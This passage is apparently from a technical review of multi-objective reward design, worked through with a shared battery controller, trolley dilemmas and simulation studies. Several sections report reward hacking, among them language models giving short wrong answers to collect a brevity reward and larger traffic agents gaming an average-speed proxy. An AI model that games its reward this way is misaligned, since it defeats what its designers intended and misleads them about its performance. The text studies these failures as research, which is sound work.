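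A smaller test varied the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2. The trained methods responded smoothly but gave lower-quality answers overall. Listing the weights in the instructions gave good answers but little control over the balance. MATO did better than the other training-free methods on the two together, but it took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a model trained for the purpose. Running its calculations in parallel reduced this to 0.12 to 0.15 seconds.

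### Weights that move during training

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that automatically changes the weights during training to explore more trade-offs and find better ones. The method doesn't follow changes in what people want, and it doesn't let users adjust the trade-offs in the finished model.

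Lu and colleagues trained language models to solve problems correctly, briefly and clearly. Some objectives stop improving early, but training with fixed weights continues to emphasize them. When the designers have no preferred weights, one version of their method estimates how much the model would improve overall from learning each objective, and shifts weight toward the objectives that would help most.

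The other version is for designers who do have preferred weights. It leaves those weights alone and multiplies the whole reward by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(gain in hypervolume)

The hypervolume is the size of the region of scores that at least one policy found so far can match or beat, and tanh keeps the gain below 1. On equity and autonomy alone, policy A covers a rectangle of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. Finding B adds 0.20, which gives a multiplier of 0.80. Finding D next adds another 0.04, which gives a multiplier of 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 for finding nothing new.

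The results depended on the starting weights. In one set of tests on mathematics problems, with half the weight on accuracy, the method raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% and made answers slightly shorter and clearer. With equal weights, answers became shorter but less clear, and accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the multiplier was too high in the equal-weight case and made the updates too aggressive.

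### Treating the stated weights as evidence

Designers can also state some weights and have the system doubt them. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the stated reward as evidence about the reward that the designers intended. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environment where they train the system. In symbols,

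probability of stating these weights ∝ exp(b × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

where b measures how good the designers are at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

Suppose the battery's designers state weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the controller learns policy A. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 would also have produced A, so the designers' satisfaction with A is only weak evidence against them. For simplicity, treat the two sets as equally likely. Adding a second battery then allows a new policy that scores 1.0 on equity, 0.6 on autonomy and 0.1 on sustainability.

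| Policy | Value at stated weights | Value at alternative weights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.655 |
| New policy | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

A controller that took the stated weights literally would switch to the new policy, while one that allowed for both possibilities would stay with A, which has the higher average and the better worst case. Training had not tested whether the designers would accept so little sustainability.

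*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The system can also ask people about the situations where it is most uncertain. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) strengthens the evidence by letting designers state a separate reward for each environment. The battery's designers could choose one set of weights that works in summer and another for winter, and the method would look for true weights that explain both choices.

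Inverse reward design still needs a list of possible true rewards. If the designers never considered noise, the list will leave it out and the controller can't account for it. The method also assumes that designers chose their weights for the behaviour those weights produced, so it treats weights copied from another project as better evidence of what the designers want than they are. Unless it asks the residents, a cautious controller may also avoid a new policy that they would have loved.

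### Voting among moral theories

Some uncertainty about weights comes from uncertainty about morality. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, assign each moral theory a credence, the probability that the theory is right. Multiplying each theory's reward by its credence and adding the results gives a weighted sum, which has the usual problem of units. Theories as different as utilitarianism and rule-based ethics may also have no common scale.

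One proposal is that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the scale of its scores. One method for this, variance voting, takes each theory's score for an action, subtracts the theory's average score across the available actions, divides by the typical spread of its scores, and multiplies by its credence. The method then adds up the results for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

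Ecoffet and Lehman tested the idea on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people on a track. In one version, the agent can do nothing, redirect the trolley towards two other people, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The rule-based theory counts only harm the agent causes, and treats pushing as worse than redirecting. The table works through a case with ten people on the track and equal credences, assuming the agent will only ever face this one decision.

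| Action | Utilitarian score | Rule-based score | Vote total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Redirect the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Redirecting wins as a compromise. It also has the highest total when the raw scores are added, but multiplying every utilitarian score by 10 would give pushing the highest total. The same change doesn't affect the result of variance voting.

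Their other method, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to cast over an episode and trains the theories to use them strategically. In the three-option case, it never redirected the trolley, apart from minor glitches, because the theory with the higher credence put all its votes behind its preferred option. In a simpler case, the number of people in danger had no effect on the outcome. It began to have an effect when the agent faced two dilemmas in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, because the theories learned to save votes when the stakes were low.

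Variance voting has its own flaw, because adding an option that every theory ranks last can change the result. If the only choices are to redirect the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten, and utilitarianism has a credence of 60%, redirecting wins. Ecoffet and Lehman then add a "doomsday" action that scores −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the other theory. Both theories rank it last, but it stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one person and ten becomes tiny, and letting the trolley hit ten wins. Nash voting didn't have this problem in their test. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, implies that no deterministic method can avoid every such defect without letting one theory dictate the outcome.

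These methods also leave the final settings open. Ecoffet and Lehman show how to train the agent in simulation with many credences as inputs, so designers can update them later without retraining it. For the battery, the competing theories could be accounts of fairness, such as equal shares and priority for the worst-off. But credences are harder to justify than preferences. A resident who cares more about autonomy can say so, while a 60% credence in a moral theory is a claim about what is true, and people disagree about what could support it.

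### Cost, choice and control

The main practical objection to keeping objectives separate is that the work grows with their number. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use between two and four. One well-known psychological theory of human values includes ten values. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the scores of MATO and its rivals generally fell as the number of preferences rose from two to ten. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, warns that keeping several dimensions separate makes training slower and less stable, although collapsing them into one score fixes a single trade-off and loses important distinctions.

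Weight-conditioned policies and mixed models need less training because they don't require a separate run for every set of weights. Designers should also count the retraining they avoid each time someone changes the weights. A fixed sum probably takes less training for a system with one owner and settled preferences, but the case for flexibility is much stronger for a shared battery that will serve changing residents for fifteen years.

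Keeping the weights open also leaves the choice of policy unresolved. Ecoffet and Lehman make this point against multi-objective learning in general, since it finds efficient trade-offs without choosing among them. Supporters can rightly reply that people choose better when they can see the outcomes, but the residents still have to agree on one policy for one battery, so the earlier difficulties with averaging and voting return. A default setting will also determine the policy for anyone who never changes it.

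*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025) lets managers of programmes such as health outreach state their wishes in ordinary language instead of choosing weights. A manager might ask, for example, that older patients get slightly more priority. A language model turns the request into an extra reward, which the system adds to the programme's original one. After each round, the language model compares the results with those of the previous round and adjusts the extra reward. In one illustration, the programme's main score fell from 82.4 to 80.7 while coverage of the chosen group rose from 22% to 27.5%. The size of the extra reward still acts as a weight, so the language model determines how much "slightly" means. A manager who doesn't check the results leaves that moral judgement to the model.

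The most serious ethical objection is that a user who controls the weights can turn an ethical term down. If one household could set the shared battery's weights to 0 for equity, 0.6 for autonomy and 0.4 for sustainability, the controller would choose policy B, which leaves two homes with nothing. Requiring a minimum weight for equity gives little protection. If the minimum were 0.3, the household could still get B by putting the remaining 0.7 on autonomy. Only a minimum above 0.5 rules out both B and C at every setting, and the controller then chooses A whatever weights the user sets.

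Restricting the menu works better. If the designers remove B and C, the policies that score below 0.55 on equity, the residents can choose freely between A and D. The designers can leave preferences such as humour or brevity to the user, because the effects fall mainly on the person who sets them. Equity also affects other people, so someone other than the household choosing the weights has to set the minimum.

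## Can a gain on one principle make up for a loss on another?

A weighted sum of average scores lets a gain on one principle make up for a loss on another, and it also lets good days make up for bad ones. People who object to trading between principles usually want balance among them or rules that hold however large the gain, while those who object to averaging want each day to be acceptable by itself.

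### Why the compromise policy never wins

No linear weights put the battery's compromise policy, D, in first place, and the proof is short. Suppose the controller runs policy A on 40% of days, B on 40% and C on 20%. Its average scores are

equity: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.60

autonomy: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.60

sustainability: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54

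D scores 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, so the mix's weighted total is at least as high as D's for any weights. The mix's total is an average of the totals for A, B and C, so at least one of the three must total at least as much as the mix, and therefore at least as much as D. D could tie with the best of the three only if sustainability had no weight, but then A or B would total at least 0.65 and D only 0.60.

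D sometimes loses narrowly. At the weights where A, B and C tie, D would rank first if its sustainability score were 0.55 instead of 0.50. Still, training only on weighted sums disadvantages residents who want balance, because A, B and C each score 0.4 on at least one principle, while D's lowest score is 0.5.

As with Harsanyi's theorem, defenders of weights can reply that a mix is available. Roijers and colleagues prove that whenever a policy lies beneath the convex hull, some mix of policies on the hull beats it. According to *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), linear weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy once policies may involve chance. D is no longer Pareto-optimal when the mix is allowed. The designers would still have to build the mix deliberately, because at the weights where A, B and C tie, every mix of them ties too, and training gives no reason to prefer 40/40/20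 to running A every day.

The mix can follow a fixed schedule instead of being random. Roijers and colleagues describe three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two goals. If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions scores higher on both goals than always taking the third. The battery could similarly follow a ten-day rota, with four days of A, four of B and two of C.

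Some people would reject both the coin and the rota. Roijers and colleagues accept that chance can be undesirable or even unethical, for example in choosing a patient's treatment. A rota avoids chance, but on four days out of ten it follows Policy B, which leaves two homes with no power. Whether the other six days make up for this depends on what the power is for. A household can do its laundry on Thursday instead of Tuesday, but extra heating on Thursday doesn't help anyone who was cold on Tuesday.

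### How heavy a penalty has to be

A designer who wants an agent to follow a rule, however much it could gain by breaking it, could try giving the rule a very large weight. Two theorems seem to conflict on whether this works. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that in any finite problem, some set of positive weights makes the best policy follow a strict ranking of values. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study agents that use fixed weights to choose between completing a task and following a rule. They prove that an agent that responds at all to the task's value will almost surely break the rule once the task is valuable enough.

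Suppose the battery controller loses 6 points for cutting power to equipment that a resident has marked as essential, but can earn points by selling that power to the grid. On an ordinary evening the sale earns 5 points, so the controller leaves the equipment on. During a price spike the sale earns 7, so it cuts the power. The penalty reliably prevents this only if it is larger than the most a sale could ever earn, so no fixed penalty is enough if those earnings have no limit.

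The theorems are compatible because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues know every possible gain before they choose the weights, while Brennan and colleagues fix the weights and then let the gain grow. The battery's designers could cap the points a sale can earn, so that a penalty of 6 stays large enough for a controller that always picks the higher total.

Brennan and colleagues' agents don't always pick the higher total. They choose the task with probability

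1 / (1 + exp(−(aT − bC)))

where T is the value of the task, C is how much the rule matters in that situation, and a and b are the weights. If bC is 6, the agent breaks the rule 27% of the time when aT is 5 and 73% of the time when aT is 7. When aT is 16, it breaks the rule more than 99.99% of the time.

The designer could make violations rare by raising b, but the same b applies where people would accept a violation. A controller with a very large b might not delay a dishwasher by ten minutes during a power shortage. Setting a to 0 stops the agent from responding to the value of the task, but the agent then does the task at most half the time, even when people nearly always want it done. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid this dilemma because they want the higher-ranked value to take priority every time.

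The result about rising stakes follows directly from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the rest of Brennan and colleagues' model. They point out that it applies to fixed linear combinations and not to every agent with a single reward, since a more flexible reward could treat some situations differently.

### Learning which trade-offs people accept

Brennan and colleagues instead propose an agent that learns from experience when people accept a trade-off. They study it in a model of selection, where developers and users copy AI systems that do well and drop those that don't. In each round, every copy of an agent faces the same situation and either does the task or follows the rule. Humans then reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. The copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear.

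Suppose humans reward the task in 80% of rounds. A single copy has the best chance of surviving a round if it does the task. But if every copy does the task, the whole population disappears the first time humans reward the rule. If a fraction f of the copies does the task, the population's long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

where p is the fraction of rounds in which humans reward the task and m is the number of new copies each successful copy makes. The rate is highest when f equals p. With m at 2, a population split 80/20 grows by about 21% per round in the long run, while one split 50/50 doesn't grow at all. Where humans never reward the task, p is 0 and the fastest-growing population never does it. The same principle therefore produces a strict rule in some situations and a trade-off in others.

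The learning agent counts how often it has met each situation, n, and how often humans rewarded the task there, k. If it starts with no leaning either way, it does the task with probability

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The value of the task doesn't appear in this formula, so raising the stakes can't lead the agent to commit a violation. Brennan and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in a simulation with 144 situations, in 60 of which humans never rewarded the task. Even with the best fixed weights, the population grew about 7% less per round than the fastest possible population. The learning agent fell short by about 0.5% after 20,000 rounds. It needed about 1,260 rounds, or nine encounters with each situation, to do better than the fixed weights.

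The learning agent also breaks rules while it learns. Brennan and colleagues calculate that when humans never reward the task, checking one copy's decision at each of 139 encounters would reveal 4.5 violations on average. A ban would prevent all of these violations, and Brennan and colleagues recommend a ban where designers are sure of the rule. But if humans reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a population under the ban disappears after 20 encounters on average.

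Later training can undo what the agent learned. Suppose it has met a situation h times and humans rewarded the rule each time. Developers then train it in a test environment that rewards only the task. After n encounters there, it breaks the rule with probability

(n + 1) / (h + n + 2)

If h is 100, this probability reaches one half after 100 encounters, but someone who checks one copy at each encounter will probably have seen a violation by the 12th. If h is 1,000, the probability takes 1,000 encounters to reach one half, but they will probably have seen a violation by the 37th. An agent that gives recent outcomes more weight is easier to change. If each new outcome moves its probability a tenth of the way towards that outcome, seven encounters are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long it spent learning from humans.

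Small neural networks behaved similarly. After about 21 task-only encounters per situation, a network that kept training on its whole history broke the rules 12% of the time in situations where humans had never rewarded the task. Two networks that trained only on the newest outcomes broke them in those situations more than 97% of the time after 3.5 encounters. An agent with fixed weights doesn't change in either environment, so it can't be corrupted by task-only training or corrected by human feedback.

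The learning agent's advantage depends on a very simple selection model. If copies that refuse a rewarded task can sometimes survive, always following the rule can be the best strategy even when humans occasionally reward breaking it. The agents also can't ask for clarification or manipulate the people who judge them, and they learn whatever humans reward, whether or not humans should reward it. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment with a language model, but their evidence so far comes from mathematics and small networks.

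Brennan and colleagues' model also fits a single shared battery poorly. If residents approved of a power cut on 5% of occasions and the controller couldn't tell those occasions from the rest, it would learn to cut the power at random 5% of the time. In the model, this random variation protects a population of copies from disappearing all at once. The neighbourhood has only one controller, so its residents would get the unwanted cuts without that protection.

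### Judging the average or each episode

Designers who reject a weighted sum still have to decide whether to apply their rule before or after averaging scores over many days. Suppose the residents judge the battery by its lowest score. If they average first, the 40/40/20 mix scores 0.60, 0.60 and 0.54, so its lowest score is 0.54 and it beats D, whose lowest is 0.50. If they instead take each day's lowest score and average those, the mix gets 0.40 and D wins. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order.

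Researchers call the first order scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives an example of each. A commuter who wants to spend less time travelling can choose the route that is fastest on average and accept an occasional slow journey. A patient cares about the result of their own treatment rather than the average across all patients.

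Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and makes tools. They created three dilemmas in which breaking a rule could earn extra points. The violations, one per dilemma, were killing a harmless creature, collecting a unit of wood beyond a limit of eight per episode, and killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away, which they counted as an unnecessary first strike.

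They trained agents in four ways:

- The simplest method subtracted 10 points for each violation. Different versions ended the episode at the first violation, ended it at the fourth, or let it continue.
- The second method used a weighted sum of the game score and the penalties, with five different weights on the penalties.
- The third used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average number of violations per episode.
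- The fourth judged each episode separately, with the rule below.

value of an episode = g × game score − number of violations

With one violation allowed, g is close to 1 for zero or one violations and close to 0 for two or more. An episode with a game score of 34 is worth 34 with no violations, about 32.9 with one and about −1.9 with two. Good episodes can't make up for the second violation, because the rule applies to each episode before any averaging.

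To train on this rule, Singh and colleagues let the agent see its running totals and, at each step, gave it a reward equal to the change in the value of the episode so far. The same method would solve the delivery truck's problem. The lower of the two clients' totals rises by 1 each time the client who is behind catches up, so ten alternating deliveries earn 5 points. The step-by-step rewards add up exactly to the episode's value only without discounting, and Singh and colleagues estimate that discounting biased their scores by up to 3 or 4 points.

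The four methods looked equally good on average scores and average violations. Each avoided nearly all killing and scored 5 to 6 points lower than an agent with no restrictions, which scored about 37. Singh and colleagues found differences when they looked at individual episodes. The table shows the agents they compared on the no-killing task, with about 2,400 episodes each.

| Method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
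|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode rule, one violation allowed | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian limit, average of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the per-episode rule never committed three violations in one episode. The Lagrangian agent did so in about nine of every thousand episodes, a small difference in absolute terms, and the linear agent did so much more often. The comparison with the linear agent isn't entirely fair, because some of its bad episodes reflect a weak penalty rather than the use of averages. Its average violation rate was about 1.8 times that of the agent with the per-episode rule. Singh and colleagues say the comparison favours the linear agent because its game score was higher, but higher scores in this game tend to come with more killing.

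Better evidence comes from another linear agent, which scored 32.9 and averaged 1.18 violations in its worst episodes. The agent with the per-episode rule did better on both measures. Singh and colleagues also gave some linear agents their running totals, but their results still followed the linear pattern. This suggests that the rule, rather than the extra information, made the difference.

Allowing more violations didn't improve the game score. As the violation budget rose from one to two to four, the score fell from 34.15 to 34.00 to 33.24, while the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 to 2.10.

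The gap was wider on the wood-gathering task. At game scores of about 34.5, the agent with the per-episode rule committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. In the worst tenth of episodes, it averaged 1.14 violations, compared with 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. But one training run collapsed, and a strong linear weight did better than the other methods on average scores and violations in that range. The rule also deducted 1 point for a violation that was worth only about 1.1, so the agent had little reason to use its allowance. The third dilemma tested very little, because even the unrestricted agent almost never struck early.

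Singh and colleagues also trained a version of the rule on pairs of episodes labelled better or worse. The labels came from their own rule, not people, so this version can't show what people value. For the third dilemma, no episode in the examples had more than one violation. The resulting formula ranked some episodes with three violations above episodes with one, and the agent lost about 1.5 points without becoming safer.

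These results support judging episodes separately when a later good episode can't repair the harm, but they all come from one game, with three training runs for each setting. Singh and colleagues accept that averages are appropriate for limits on long-run totals, such as energy use. Their rule still allows some trading. Killing one creature counts as 1 point toward the limit and earns about 2.5, so an agent with a limit of one has a reason to kill once in every episode. The length of an episode therefore matters morally, because a limit of one serious power cut per episode could mean one a day or one a year for the battery's residents.

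A single decision can matter over several periods. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, imagine three workers with different skill levels sharing three jobs that expose them to a toxic substance. One rule limits the dose to about 25 units a day, and another limits it to about 400 a month. If the most skilled worker does the most toxic job every day, the daily dose is about 17.5 units, within the daily limit. But over 30 days it adds up to about 525, well over the monthly limit.

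Mertens and colleagues trained schedulers under different exposure rules, with three runs for each rule. The scheduler trained with a rule applied to each month separately rotated the jobs and kept everyone's exposure near 400 units. The scheduler trained with a rule applied to the average over many months overexposed the least skilled worker to protect the other two. A scheduler trained with the daily, monthly and average rules combined overexposed that worker even more.

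The experiment doesn't show that judging each month protects everyone. The monthly rule scores each worker from 0 to 1, with 0.5 at the limit of 400 units, and adds up the three scores. Three workers at the limit therefore total 1.5. Giving the least skilled worker the most toxic job every day totals more than 1.9, because that worker scores almost 0 but the other two score nearly 1. The monthly scheduler should therefore also have overexposed the least skilled worker. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each rule, which may explain why it didn't. Once a worker's dose is far above the limit, the score barely changes, so further harm to that worker hardly lowers the total. A rule meant to protect that worker would have to keep adding penalties as the dose rises, or forbid doses above the limit.

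## How much does behaviour change when a weight is wrong?

Designers who accept trade-offs between principles can still train a system with the wrong weights. Some errors don't affect the system's behaviour, but a shift of 0.01 in a single weight can produce a completely different controller. Wrong weights are also hard to recognise, because other mistakes can produce the same behaviour.

### Three errors with the same result

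Suppose the right weights for the battery are 0.5 for equity, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for sustainability, so the controller should learn policy A. Instead it learns B, which leaves two of the four homes with nothing. Any of three errors could have caused this.

The designers may have used the wrong weights. If they set equity at 0.3 and autonomy at 0.5, B totals 0.65 and A totals 0.57.

The weights may be right even though one of the terms measures the wrong thing. Suppose the equity term compares two streets instead of four homes. Policy A delivers 4 and 6 kilowatt-hours to the two homes on each street, so the streets tie and A scores 1.0 on equity. Policy B delivers 0 and 14 on one street and 0 and 6 on the other. The Gini index between the streets is only 0.2, so B scores 0.8, even though one home on each street gets no power. B now beats A by 0.75 to 0.72, and the controller learns B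 as long as C and D score below 0.9 on the new measure.

Or they may have left equity out. If the only terms are autonomy, weighted 0.3, and sustainability, weighted 0.2, B totals 0.35, ahead of C at 0.30, D at 0.28 and A at 0.22.

Adjusting the weights doesn't reliably reveal which error the designers made. If the equity weight was too low, raising it makes A score highest again. If the error was measuring equity by street, raising the weight above about 0.54 also puts A ahead of B, so the designers may conclude that the weight was the problem. But the equity term would still give a perfect score to a policy that supplies one home on each street and not the home next door. If the equity term is missing, no weights on the other two terms can select A, because C matches A on autonomy and beats it on sustainability. Designers who lower the autonomy weight until B loses will get C, which has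 the same equity score as B.

### The switching point

Keep the sustainability weight at 0.2 and write w for the equity weight, so the autonomy weight is 0.8 − w. The totals are then

A: 0.42 + 0.5w

B: 0.80 − 0.5w

Policies A and B score equally when w is 0.38. A is the best policy anywhere between 0.38 and 0.8, so designers don't need to decide between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.37 the controller learns B instead, which lowers equity from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises autonomy from 0.4 to 0.9.

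*The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a general proof that the best policy can change abruptly when the reward barely changes. If two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it the only best choice.

Unlike the behaviour, the loss in value changes gradually. A's total exceeds B's by w − 0.38, where w is the equity weight. If the controller learns B when A was right, the regret (the value lost, measured by the true weights) is therefore the true equity weight minus 0.38.

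| Equity weight in training | True equity weight | Policy learned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.39 | A | 0 |
| 0.37 | 0.39 | B | 0.01 |
| 0.37 | 0.50 | B | 0.12 |
| 0.37 | 0.70 | B | 0.32 |

The largest weight error in the table, 0.40, causes no loss because the true and training weights are on the same side of the switching point. An error of 0.02 changes the policy but causes a loss of only 0.01, because the two policies are almost equally good near that point. The loss is large when the true weight is far from the switching point and the training weight is on the other side.

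This pattern holds for any weighted sum if training finds the best policy. The learned policy scores at least as well as any other policy on the training weights, so any shortfall on the true weights, called regret, comes from the difference between the two sets of weights. The regret is at most the sum, over all terms, of the error in each weight times the largest gap between policies on that term. The gaps depend on the units, so a small error in the weight of a term with a wide range can cause a large regret.

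A regret of 0.01 is small only if the true weights are an acceptable way to judge the result. Under those weights, the gain in autonomy almost fully offsets the fall in equity, but the people in the two homes that lose power may disagree.

### Wrong weights in simulation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of faulty rewards. They trained agents on a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants, and scored them on a separate "true" reward. They built nine proxies in four simulations: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the video game Riverraid.

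Pan and colleagues call an error a misweighting if the proxy and the true reward cover the same goals but weight them differently. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different measure for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. In an error of scope, the proxy measures only part of what matters, such as traffic on motorways but not on local streets. They have no separate class for missing terms, and they count a COVID reward that ignores political costs as an ontological error.

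| Type of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Sudden shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only misweighting that did harm was too small a penalty for changing lanes. Making the penalty too small for acceleration, harm to health in the pandemic or jerky movement in the game didn't lower the true reward as the agents' neural networks grew. The battery suggests that this is because a wrong weight does no harm if it selects the same policy as the right one.

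The count may understate the problem, given other results in the same paper. When the researchers trained agents for longer on the misweighted Riverraid reward, the true reward first rose and then fell. They also built a benchmark for detecting bad policies, which one of them labelled by comparing the policies' true rewards. That researcher marked 7 of 10 policies as problematic for one traffic misweighting and 9 of 12 for the other.

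Their main finding is that more capable agents often did worse by the true reward. They varied the size of the neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, and larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In one traffic test, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a busy road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the main road did not have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

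The change was abrupt, and Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would miss it. The battery's designers could run into the same problem with an equity weight of 0.3. A weak learning system might never discover how to run policy B, so the neighbourhood would get something closer to policy A. The error in the weight would show only after the system was upgraded.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that policies can stay stable for long stretches of ordinary training and then shift abruptly when the system finds a better strategy, so a sudden change in behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is faulty.

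People can also disagree about which reward is the true one. In the insulin test, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the view of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment. A patient with good insurance could call the same result a success.

### Larger models and easier goals

Recent work on language models qualifies the finding about capability. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked their rewards less, but the hacking rate was still 11.9% with 32 billion parameters and the better of its reward designs. The study compares reward designs, not weights, so it is only indirect evidence about weight errors.

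Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied sums of rewards directly by training models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, with a main reward for correctness and a second reward for something easier, such as a short answer. In nearly every setting, conventional ways of combining the two reduced the models' correctness. The combined reward kept rising because the models earned the easier reward almost every time. A model trained on the plain sum, when asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, replied "1" with no working, although the correct answer is 4.

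A simplified version of their analysis shows why the right weight depends on the model. Suppose a serious attempt is correct with probability p but too long to earn the brevity reward, while a quick guess is always short and always wrong. The attempt earns more on average only if

p × weight on correctness > weight on brevity

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an attempt earns more than a guess only when p, the model's chance of solving the problem, is above 0.25. These weights therefore encourage effort on easy problems and discourage it on hard ones. A guess earns 0.20, while an attempt earns 0.32 on problems that the model solves 40% of the time and 0.16 on problems that it solves 20% of the time.

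Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Lowering the weight on the easier reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The formula doesn't fully explain this, since a low enough weight should work whenever p is above zero. One possible reason is that the model can't solve some problems at all. On those problems, any positive weight on brevity favours guessing, and the habit could spread to other problems.

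Their remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts was 22.0% when the two rewards were added together and 58.1% under this rule. In a simplified model of training, they prove that training then favours correctness for any positive weight on brevity, provided that correct answers are possible. The rule gives one reward priority over the other, so the designers still have to choose the right one to put first. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and give priority to the one that changes the model least. This method chose correctness in all their tests. It might not choose an ethical term, because teaching a system to behave more fairly could require a large change.

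*GDPO* (2026) similarly reports that when one objective was much easier than the others, models often concentrated on it whatever the weights. Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one solved this, and changing the weights then affected behaviour more as intended. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that GRPO, a common training algorithm, favours rewards that vary more, so the effective weights differ from the stated ones.

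Training on the true weights isn't always best when learning is imperfect. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, searched almost exhaustively over weights on three terms: the task's own reward, how far that reward exceeded the agent's expectations and how far it exceeded a fixed aspiration level. The researchers judged every agent only on the task's own reward. Agents that also trained on the other two terms learned faster and did much better in many environments, partly because dissatisfaction led them to explore. They did worse when the aspiration level was too high.

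Designers may also be unable to correct a weight after training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, considers a system that predicts whether an event will happen. If a missed event is four times as bad as a false alarm, the user should act whenever the probability is at least 20%. Designers can build that preference into training by weighting the errors, or train the system to report accurate probabilities and apply the 20% cutoff afterwards. Weighted training can push a 10% case and a 30% case towards the same score, and if the scores end up equal, no later cutoff can separate the cases. Gans therefore favours adding preferences after training when goals may change. The argument relies on weighting making the system learn less detail, which isn't true of every weighting, and on users being able to apply the cutoff correctly.

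### Terms left out

If a reward omits something people care about, better weights on the remaining terms may not help. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The person always benefits from more of any attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, so lowering one always frees resources for the others.

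If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of them slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, so it would not have finished optimising.

That isn't necessarily a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the person's overall value below any level one cares to name:

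- Among the possible states that are worth at least a given amount to the person, no attribute can rise or fall without limit. In other words, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the result holds for every set of positive weights on the included attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content platform that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The overall value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the platform starts with 3, 3, 6 and 6, which total 18. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement, with equal weights, would raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others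 to zero, lowering the total to about 14.1. Losses can be unlimited only if attributes can keep falling and keep freeing resources. Here the loss stops at zero because the limit uses squares, so pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources.

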